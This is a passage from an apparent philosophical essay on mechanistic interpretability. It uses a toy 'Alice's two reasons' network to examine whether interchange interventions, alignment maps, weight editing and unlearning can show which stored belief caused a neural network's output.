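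Other work changes how researchers look for the alignment. *PLOT* (2026) uses a technique called optimal transport instead of learning a rotation from the start. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does not use a simple model that can be run to produce predictions, and it performs about as well as distributed alignment search when both have the same data and training. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the statistical problem that accuracy measured on a sample of swaps is only an estimate.

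*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) brings several definitions of causal abstraction under one condition: translating the network's state into the simple model and then intervening there must give the same result as intervening on the network and then translating. The paper also proposes a stricter relation, in which each equation of the simple model corresponds to a piece of the network's own computation, but leaves open how often this relation holds in practice.

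### A test for Alice's two reasons

Suppose a network takes a description of the day and outputs whether Alice goes to the office. The description may include a reason to see her assistant, a reason to send e-mail, both or neither. In the simple model, each reason has its own variable, and Alice goes if either reason is present. A search has proposed a location in the activations for each variable, which may be a set of units or a set of directions.

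If we take a day with both reasons and remove one, by copying in the activations at its location from a day with neither, we learn almost nothing. Alice would still go whether the other reason was enough or the location had no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about any two components joined by "or". Removing either one from a run with both has no effect, but adding either one to a run with neither does. When the components are joined by "and", removing either one has an effect, but adding only one does not. Alpaca's two price checks are joined by "and", so Wu and colleagues could change a "yes" to a "no" by changing one of them.

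A test is informative only if the other reason is absent or we remove both. The table compares the simple model's predictions with what we would see if the location were idle, and if it carried only the final decision to go. In the row where we copy both locations, the last two columns assume that both are idle and that both carry the decision, respectively.

| Base day | What we copy, and from which day | Simple model | Idle location | Location carries the decision |
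|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | Assistant location, from a day with neither | Goes | Goes | Stays |
| Both reasons | Both locations, from a day with neither | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Assistant only | Assistant location, from a day with neither | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Neither | Assistant location, from a day with the assistant only | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Assistant only | Assistant location, from a day with e-mail only | Stays | Goes | Goes |

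The last row is the most useful single test, because only a location that carries the assistant and not the e-mail gives the predicted answer. Overall accuracy would hide this difference. Across all 16 combinations of the four kinds of day, an idle location and a location that carries only the decision would each match the simple model in 12, for an accuracy of 75%.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) solves a similar problem. A robot's reach might depend on where the objects are, on which object the instruction names, or on the location of the target. The researchers made swaps in three sets of cases, each holding one of these variables constant. Transferring each variable would produce a different pattern of results across the three sets, so the pattern shows which variable a swap transferred. For Alice, we would compare swaps between days that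 differ only in the assistant with swaps between days that differ only in the e-mail.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found one of these misleading locations in a trained network. They trained GPT-2-small, a small language model, to judge statements of the form "(o1 and o2) or o3", and it reached 99.7% accuracy. Such a statement can be true in two ways, just as Alice has two reasons to go. They first looked for a location that carried the final answer, and one scored 78%.

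Li and colleagues then sorted the questions into groups within which the swaps worked. In one group, the route through o1 and o2 was nearly always false, so the answer nearly always matched o3, and a location that carried only o3 appeared to carry the whole answer. By my arithmetic, such a location should score about 81% on randomly chosen pairs, which is close to what they found. They later located o3 and the combination of o1 and o2 separately. This is good evidence that a trained network can keep two sufficient routes distinct. They did not test which route produced the answer when both were true.

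The network's output probabilities can reveal effects that its answer doesn't. If Alice's two reasons add up, removing one may lower the probability of "go" from 99% to 90%. The answer stays the same, but the drop shows that the location was not idle. If the probability doesn't change, the reason may have been idle, or the other reason may have been enough to keep it at 99%. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes components that work like "and", like "or" and like a sum. Removing one input from a run that has them all reveals the "and" and sum components but misses part of the "or" kind, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends both removing inputs and restoring them.

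*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that a model comparing two quantities can use the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find directions for each difference. Changing activations along these directions steered the model's decisions more strongly than changing them along directions for the overall size of each quantity. The two differences can favour opposite answers, which makes their effects easier to tell apart than those of two reasons that both favour going to the office.

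### Which reason it was on Monday

If Alice's network passed every test in the table, we would know that it treats her two reasons as separate variables, either of which is enough. But we still wouldn't know whether it used only the assistant, only the e-mail, or both on Monday, when both reasons were present.

To distinguish these cases, we need to add a variable to the simple model for each reason, representing whether the network *uses* it, as in Clouseau's case. We also need a location in the network for each of these variables, later in the computation than the locations for the reasons. We can then apply the 2015 definition of an actual cause by removing one reason while holding the other reason's "use" location at the value it had in Monday's run. Holding it there is an interchange intervention with Monday's run as the source.

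| What the network used on Monday | Remove the assistant, and let the rest run | Remove the assistant, and hold the use of e-mail as it was | Remove the e-mail, and hold the use of the assistant as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant only | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| The e-mail only | Goes | Goes | Stays |
| Both | Goes | Goes | Goes |

The simple removal gives the same result in every row, but the last two columns together separate all three cases.

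This experiment depends on the general tests having succeeded first. Suppose we find a location that was inactive on Monday and take it to represent Alice's use of the e-mail reason. Its inactivity is evidence that she didn't act on that reason only if the location becomes active on days when e-mail is her only reason, and activating it is enough to send her to the office. Otherwise, we may have frozen an unrelated part of the network, or the match may come from an alignment map flexible enough to fit almost anything.

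The results of the general tests also have to hold on the day in question. Li and colleagues showed that an alignment can be almost perfect for one group of inputs and fail for another. If Alice's network has an accuracy of 90% over all kinds of day, Monday could be in the other 10%. To learn about Monday, an experimenter should therefore check the swaps on days as similar to it as possible, especially other days when both reasons were present.

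## Do such tests discover a belief's role or impose one?

Every interchange intervention depends on an alignment map, and the investigator decides which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues allowed rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits other maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on the map, then under weak assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm that solves its task, where an algorithm is a simple causal model like those we compared with Alice's network. Without such a limit, a perfect score would therefore be no evidence of how the network works.

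### Why an unlimited map always succeeds

The theorem allows any map that gives each state of a layer's activations its own code, so we can always translate the code back. A swap works as it did with rotations, except that we copy part of the source's code into the base's before translating back. The proof makes five assumptions.

1. We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
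2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already answers correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

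Alice's case shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer of her network has a different state for each kind of day, and we give each state a code of two numbers, either of which alone identifies the kind of day.

| Kind of day | Code | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reason | 0, 0 | Stays |
| Assistant only | 1, 1 | Goes |
| E-mail only | 2, 2 | Goes |
| Both reasons (Monday) | 3, 3 | Goes |

Suppose the first number is the location for using the e-mail. To find out what moved Alice on Monday, we remove the assistant and keep the use of the e-mail as it was that day. We start from the e-mail-only day, which has code 2, 2, and copy in the first number from Monday, which gives 3, 2.

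No day has the code 3, 2, so we can choose which activations it stands for. If we choose activations that make the network answer "stay", the test shows that Alice went on Monday only for her assistant. If we choose ones that make it answer "go", the test shows that the e-mail moved her, either alone or together with the assistant. The third assumption guarantees that both kinds of activations exist.

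We can treat every other swap the same way. A mixed code such as 3, 2 records both the base and the source, so we can work out what the algorithm would output and choose activations that produce it. We never run out of unused activations, because there are only countably many mixed codes and uncountably many suitable settings. The map can't affect runs in which we copy nothing, so the fifth assumption covers those.

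So if we put no limits on the map, we can describe the same network on the same Monday as acting on either reason. The map works like a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only needs to be able to output "go" and "stay".

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps, which were neural networks that could run in reverse. They first repeated the 2023 experiment in which a three-layer network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer separate there. With a ten-layer flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on a network with its random starting weights.

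They then tested language models on *indirect object identification*. If Juana and Kristi are at a bar and Kristi gives a mango to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The models had 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. But a flexible map could align the algorithm with models of every size, and interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for models with random weights.

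A model with random weights has not learned to use the order of the names, so the map must have supplied the method. The map had also learned something quite narrow, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

One algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copied the first object into a variable, scored about 50% with every kind of map, even the flexible ones. Further tests suggested that the network did hold this information, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the low score to the limited capacity of their map. So a low score can also result from the limits of the map.

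### Is it enough to allow only linear maps?

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. Rotations are linear maps that preserve lengths and angles. Some evidence suggests that this limit helps. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer flexible map scored almost perfectly before and throughout training, whereas a rotation's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did. But Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so a rotation may also learn part of the task.

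We also have reason to expect linear codes, because units add up weighted inputs, so the next layer needs only one step to read a variable that lies along a direction. A more complicated code takes more computation to read, and if the map does that computation, we can't tell whether the network ever does. That is a reason to limit how much the map computes, but networks may still use non-linear codes, since their later layers can compute non-linear functions too.

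Researchers have found some non-linear codes. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols developed "onion" representations that are clearly non-linear. One study reported that a model trained on the game Othello represents the board non-linearly, though Nanda and others have reported contrary evidence. Sutter and colleagues also cite a study in which non-linear probes recovered grammatical structure from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. But as the last section explained, a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use.

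Some of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear code. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts it as a linear code with more than one dimension. The usual method can handle the circle, because it can use a rotation to isolate the plane containing the circle and then copy both coordinates together.

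The same paper reported no known non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model as of August 2025. This is weak evidence that there are none, because most searches used linear maps and would have missed them.

When a rotation finds a variable in one layer of a trained network but not in another, the investigator has discovered something about the network, although counting only rotations was the investigator's choice. Sutter and colleagues say this choice has to be made case by case. They are inclined to think linear maps describe their language model better, but admit they can't justify this formally.

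### Linear maps that make a reason idle

Allowing all linear maps, not only rotations, is enough to change the answer about Alice. Suppose her network has two hidden units. Unit A is 1 when she has a reason to see her assistant and 0 otherwise, and unit E does the same for e-mail. She goes if A + E is more than 0.5. On Monday both units are 1, and it seems obvious that both reasons contributed. The table shows three linear maps for this network and the results of the two tests meant to show which reasons she acted on.

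| Use of the assistant | Use of the e-mail | Values on Monday | Remove the assistant, hold the use of e-mail | Remove the e-mail, hold the use of the assistant | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | 1 and 1 | Goes | Goes | Both |
| A | E − A | 1 and 0 | Stays | Goes | The assistant only |
| A − E | E | 0 and 1 | Goes | Stays | The e-mail only |

The second map also passes the general test. E − A is 1 only when e-mail is Alice's only reason, as it should be if e-mail is a backup reason. If we copy E − A between any two of the four kinds of day, the network always gives the answer we would expect if she used the e-mail only as a backup.

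Under the second map, though, removing the assistant sets A to 0, and holding E − A at 0 then forces E to 0 as well. This removes both reasons, although the map represents it as removing only one. The map makes the e-mail idle on Monday by subtracting A from E, which the network doesn't do.

No rotation can fully reproduce this result. The best one gives the expected answer for 15 of the 16 swaps, and it fails on the swap that decides what happened on Monday. So limiting ourselves to rotations gives the sensible answer here, but only if we check that swap as well as the overall accuracy.

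*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps can also impose variables on trained language models. A *parasite feature* combines two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation. One separates the inputs into groups, and the other changes the output. The map links them, so that copying the value along the first direction moves the activations along the second.

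Researchers searched a language model for a rule that English doesn't have, that a verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". The model doesn't follow this rule. Rotations alone had only a modest effect, but with a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates, they found a location where a swap changed the verb as the false rule predicts.

Their second task was addition, which the language model Llama performed with over 99% accuracy on two-digit numbers. One plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. Earlier researchers could not find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found a location that seemed to encode it. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two directions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. They point out that other parts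 of a model can compensate for a missing one, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not use the location.

They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has one direction that separates the inputs cleanly enough and another that controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. To check for parasites, they suggest moving the activations to many points in the plane that the map uses and recording the output at each. They tried this on a real rule, subject-verb agreement, and found that singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural sentences lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

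### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a related problem earlier in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The first unit holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, and the third holds x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the second would affect the output if it were active.

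Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5, so that the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we copy only the component along the direction that weights the first two units equally, the base activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had copied x itself. Normally only the third unit carries x to the output. The copied direction appears to carry it because copying uses the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

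Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names. They used distributed alignment search to look for the names' order in a block of hidden units in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little, and in the *residual stream*, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. They then repeated each swap without the part of the learned direction that they classed as disconnected. The second column of the table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name the swap removed. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

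| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the hidden units in the block | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

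The direction in the block lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues regard the residual stream direction as a real representation of the names' order. They conclude that a successful swap needs further evidence, but not that the method always misleads.

A dormant pathway is like a reason that Alice has but doesn't act on, because both would have an effect if activated. An experimenter who accidentally activates such a pathway learns what could have caused Alice to go to the office, and may mistake it for the actual cause.

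Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition also classes intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the examples found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They argued that a layer may represent a variable along a direction only part of which affects later layers, so a disconnected part is not evidence that the variable is false.

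The reply is right that a disconnected part alone proves little. The test in the table is better evidence because it measures how much of the effect remains without that part. But Makelov and colleagues admit that the difference between a real and an illusory direction is artificial in their three-unit network. Rotating the hidden layer puts the illusory direction in the third unit's place without changing what the network computes. They argue that in GPT-2 such a change would have to mix activations from different components. Their distinction therefore depends on the model's division into components being significant.

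Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a check that doesn't rely on that division. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. On one benchmark, the median score of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of the whole state. A part can have more effect than the whole when the rest works against it. If one part pushes the answer up by 3 and the rest pulls it down by 2, the whole raises it by only 1, and a search that rewards larger effects will find the first part.

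When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. Similarly, in the names experiment, the learned direction in the block removed 46.7% of the preference, while the whole block removed none. A large effect is therefore not evidence that the search has found the right location.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even a map that avoids these problems may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between two models under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

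Some of this is harmless. A model in which Alpaca checks only the lower price limit is compatible with one in which it checks both, because the first just leaves out the upper limit. But the three maps of Alice's network conflict over whether her e-mail reason had any effect on Monday, so we need to exclude at least two of them to know why she went.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) suggests testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first saying what that interpretation is. Such a test could show that two people's memories work in the same way, but not which of two reasons either person acted on, because that requires an interpretation.

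### A role in the network or in the description

On a *realist* reading of these tests, a belief's role is a fact about the network. We have good evidence of that role when we can find it with a simple map that also predicts the results of interventions we didn't use to find the map. On a *descriptive* reading, the role belongs to our description of the network. The network has only weights and activations, and saying that one belief was active and another idle is one way of organising them, which may be more or less useful.

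The realist needs predictions about new kinds of intervention, not just new examples. The parasite features worked even on sentences that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of training, and the evidence against the carrying feature was that the model could add without it. The realist also has to say what makes a map simple. Rotations are simpler than the ten-layer maps, but Alice's two units show that the answer can depend on whether we allow a stretch, and there is no agreed reason to draw the line there.

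But some facts hold whatever map we choose. Suppose that in a second network the assistant unit blocks the e-mail unit, so that E is 1 only when the e-mail is Alice's only reason. On Monday the units are then 1 and 0, the same as on a day when she has only the assistant to see. Because the activations are identical, no map can treat the e-mail as active on one day and idle on the other, so the e-mail was idle on Monday under any map. The theorem doesn't apply to this network because different days produce the same activations, which violates its second assumption.

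This gives the realist a clear case, but it may be rare. If language models keep some trace of every input in every layer, as Sutter and colleagues think, a flexible map will usually have enough information to make either reason active.

The descriptive reading suits people who already think that we choose reasons by how well they make sense of an action. Halpern similarly accepts that the cause of a forest fire can depend on which variables we include. But the descriptive reading doesn't meet Davidson's challenge as he intended it. If one acceptable map makes Alice's e-mail reason causally inactive and another makes it active, the maps give us two descriptions of her trip but no fact about which reason caused it.

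The same difference matters for Ramsey and colleagues' demand that critics show a hidden code to be likely, not merely possible. Showing that such a code is possible does little to support the critics' case, because the 2025 theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that a sufficiently flexible code for separate variables exists in almost any network. The experiments found such codes even in networks that had learned nothing.

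Ramsey and colleagues compared such a code with a word processor's. The word processor itself uses its code to find and erase a sentence, so the code is more than an observer's way of describing the memory. A critic can meet their demand only with a code that the network uses in the same way, and only the realist reading claims to find one. On the descriptive reading, Ramsey and colleagues could accept every successful swap and still maintain that nothing in the network makes one belief active and the other idle.

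## Can changing activations show that a stored belief was the cause?

Suppose an experimenter finds a location in Alice's network that carries her use of the belief about her assistant. The location holds that information only while she is deciding whether to go to the office, but her weights have held the belief for years. What can we learn about the lasting belief by changing a brief activation?

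### Patterns and dispositions

Some critics suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that Network A encodes each belief as the activation pattern that a sentence produces in the network's four hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in a four-dimensional space. Every sentence has its own point, so the patterns are separate even though the beliefs share the same weights.

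Ramsey and colleagues replied that an activation pattern does not last the way a belief does. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. People have an enormous number of such beliefs at once, but a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, and it has the pattern for a given sentence only while processing that sentence.

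This is a good reason to deny that the pattern is the stored belief, but the pattern could still be what happens when the network uses the belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls beliefs and desires *occurrent* when they are active at a given time and *dispositional* when a person has them even while they are inactive. He takes a neural network's activations to encode the occurrent ones and its weights to encode the dispositional ones.

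Critics had offered Ramsey and colleagues much the same division. They proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to produce a particular activation pattern when it receives the sentence "Dogs have fur". The network has this disposition even when it isn't receiving the sentence, just as a sugar cube is soluble when there is no water nearby.

They answered that these dispositions last but are not separate. Clouseau can infer that the butler is lying from one of his own beliefs without using the other, or he can be reporting a conclusion he reached earlier. They saw no way to make sense of the claim that a network's disposition to respond to one sentence did or did not play a part in its response to another. They argued that the state that produces one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the state that produces another.

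### Two dispositions in one piece of copper

Copper conducts both electricity and heat, and the same free electrons are mainly responsible for both, so nobody can remove the electrons that carry current and leave the ones that carry heat. Yet a copper rod with one end in a fire conducts heat without carrying a current, and a rod at an even temperature carries a current when someone connects a battery. Different events trigger the two dispositions, and we can easily tell which one was at work. So sharing the same weights in a neural network does not show that two dispositions must always be active together.

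In Network A, the sentence "Cats have fur" triggers the disposition to respond to it, so that disposition is idle when the network answers any other question. Clouseau's belief about the train, by contrast, can help him answer a question about the butler. A network could use a belief in this way only if the question about the butler led it to produce, while working out its answer, something like the pattern it produces when asked about the train.

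Network A has no room for such an intermediate step, because its input passes through a single row of hidden units to the output. A network with many layers might have room for one. Ramsey and colleagues are right that Network A's dispositions cannot play the role of Clouseau's beliefs, but this is because the network has no intermediate steps. Shared weights alone would not prevent dispositions from playing that role.

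### Which part of the weights an input needs

Researchers have also begun to look for separate parts in a network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took a small language model with 67 million weights and wrote each of its weight matrices as a sum of many simple parts. They chose the parts so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and so that removing any combination of the others leaves its output nearly unchanged. To check this, they searched for the removals that would change the output most.

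In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), each such part reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes along another. A part is active, or *fires*, on a word if a measure of its importance for that word is above zero. The part lasts because it belongs to the weights, but it is active only on some occasions.

We found several ways to divide the three-unit network's weights of 0.6 and 0.6 between the two beliefs, with no reason to prefer any of them. If we require two parts, each needed for just one question, only one division meets the requirement.

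| Part | Weights | Contribution to the e-mail answer | Contribution to the assistant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 1.2 and −0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Assistant | −0.6 and 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both together | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

However, if we only require as few active parts as possible, we could also treat all the weights as a single part that answers both questions. Each question would still need just one part, so we can't use this requirement to determine whether the network holds two items or one.

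The method has another limitation when two reasons are each sufficient. Suppose either of two parts alone would give the same output. Removing both changes the output, so the method must count at least one as needed, and because it selects as few parts as possible, it will count only one. It would therefore identify only one reason for Alice's action, even if both had been operating.

The parts that Bushnaq and colleagues describe are not beliefs either. One responds to certain linking verbs, for example, and others help the model close brackets or choose between "his" and "her". But someone who understands what the parts do can use them to change the model, as Bushnaq and colleagues did when they rewrote by hand the part of its computation that predicts emotions.

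Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found separation on a larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six language models 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of the model's neurons that mattered most. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%.

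This shows that the models use partly different neurons for different abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, but not that they use different neurons for different beliefs. Alice would use the same abilities to think about her assistant's working days and about the office's internet connection, so both beliefs could share all their weights even in a model whose grammar and arithmetic were entirely separate.

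### Three ways to take a belief away

To show that Clouseau's stored belief about the train caused his conclusion, we need evidence that the belief brought the cancelled train to mind and that this thought led to the conclusion. Changing activations tests only the second step. The train might have come to mind because the question mentioned it, and then the stored belief might have played no part.

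To find out whether the stored belief was responsible, an experimenter has to change the weights, either by editing them or by retraining the network without the item, and these two methods remove different things.

| Intervention | What it takes away | What we learn about Alice | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing activations during one run | Her use of the belief on this occasion | What she would have done on Monday if she had the belief but had not used it | Anything else those activations carry in that run |
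| Editing the weights | The belief itself, or her ability to use it | What she would do if she lost this belief now and kept the rest | Other beliefs that share the weights, on every later occasion |
| Retraining without the item | The experience of learning it | What she would do if nobody had ever taught her this | Potentially every weight, including what she learned later |

Retraining may not remove the belief. If we never train the three-unit network on the assistant question, it still answers "yes". *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a model retrained without a particular Wikipedia article. The model could still predict some facts that had appeared only in that article, and the paper suggests that it could infer them from shared knowledge or from the most similar article. Retraining therefore shows what difference an item made to the network's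 history, not whether the network used the item on Monday.

Halpern's definition shows how to combine interventions on weights and activations. We would edit the weights so that Clouseau no longer believed that the train was cancelled, then ask about the butler while holding the "use of the hotel" location at its activations from the original run. If he no longer reached the conclusion, the stored belief about the train was a cause. The experiment works only if the edit leaves his other beliefs unchanged and the location's activations keep the same meaning.

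### Early work on finding and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) intervened on both activations and weights in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method for activations, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
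2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one set of activations from the clean run, to see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last word of the name, recovered 8.7 points. The paper concluded that the blocks of hidden units in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reads its name.

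To test this, they edited the weights of one such block with a method called *Rank-One Model Editing*, or ROME. It treats the weights as a memory that returns an output for each input. For one output, the rule is

new weights = old weights + (wanted output − present output) × d,

where d = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Here k is the input whose output we want to change, and C summarises the inputs that the block usually receives. Among all the changes that produce the wanted output for k, this one disturbs the outputs for the usual inputs least.

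In the three-unit network, the rule finds the same change that earlier removed one belief and kept the other. The direction d for changing the assistant answer is about (−0.67, 1.33). The e-mail question has inputs of 1 and 0.5, which give this direction a total of 0, so moving the weights along it leaves the e-mail answer unchanged. Lowering the assistant answer from 0.9 to 0.3 adds −0.6 × d to the weights, which become 1.0 and −0.2. In a larger memory that stores more items than each output has weights, there may be no direction that changes one answer and leaves all the others unchanged.

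Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the model preferred the false answer in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. It still preferred the true answer about similar subjects in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training changed the answer just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. The edits worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", though a person who lost the belief would lose both.

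Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits do not work best where tracing locates a fact, though they should if tracing finds where the model stores it. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they compared the tracing result with the success of a ROME edit in the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13. Across the layers they tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

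ROME could change many facts that tracing had placed in layers ROME does not normally edit. An edit can therefore override a fact without changing the weights where tracing locates it. The same problem affects edits to activations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case in which such edits seem to give strong evidence that a behaviour is localized at a location, although it clearly is not localized there.

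### Whether an edit removes the old belief

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied what happens to the original fact after an edit with ROME or MEMIT, a related method that can change many facts at once. They trained a *mask*, a rule that deletes a fixed set of weights from the edited layer, to make the model prefer its original answers again. Then they applied the same mask to edits of facts not used in training.

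In three models, deleting 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer's weights restored the preference for the original answer in 68% to 82% of these new cases. The mask that selected which weights to delete had been trained on other facts, so it could not have supplied the answers. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the original facts without erasing them. The edited weights produce an exaggerated signal, and later layers attend to it so strongly that the original fact has no effect on the answer.

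Suppose we edit Alice's network to remove her belief about e-mail, and she goes to the office anyway. If the edit only suppressed the belief, she still has it, and we have learned what she does when it cannot affect her. This is closer to what we learn from changing activations than the table suggested, although the edit's effect lasts beyond one run.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether implanted facts behave like beliefs. The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, including the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. They checked whether the model used a claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget in the cake example, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

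Direct edits to the weights did badly on these tests, often implanting one consequence of the claim without the others. When given instructions in the prompt, the model used the claim but gave it up under pressure. Models trained on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true often passed all the tests, except when the claim was obviously false. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

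Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs of background and supporting reasons for each claim, so the documents did not teach any claim in isolation. The method that produced something most like a belief therefore changed a whole cluster of beliefs, as Egan would expect, and we cannot use it to learn what Alice would do if only one of her beliefs were different.

Changing one fact should also change some of its neighbours. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), changing a person's team should change the facts that depend on the team, but not the person's nationality. The paper finds that even a modest edit can corrupt unrelated facts close to the edited one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test of 100 edits about well-known subjects, models scored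 only 0.41 to 0.73 at keeping certain other facts about the same subject intact. These scores cover only the edits that took effect, which ranged from 18 to 99 depending on the condition, so we cannot safely use them to compare models.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, found that a model can often recover a removed fact through several steps of reasoning from related knowledge. The model forgot the fact much more thoroughly when they also removed some of the supporting facts. But if we remove the facts that support Alice's belief about her assistant, we no longer know what she would have done if she had lacked only that belief. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also notes that a little further training can often bring removed knowledge back, so much of it may still be in the weights.

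Researchers have had more success with memorised passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting a limited number of weights removed memorised text with only a modest effect on other text, although larger deletions damaged the model generally. A memorised passage is easier to isolate than a belief because little else in the model depends on it.

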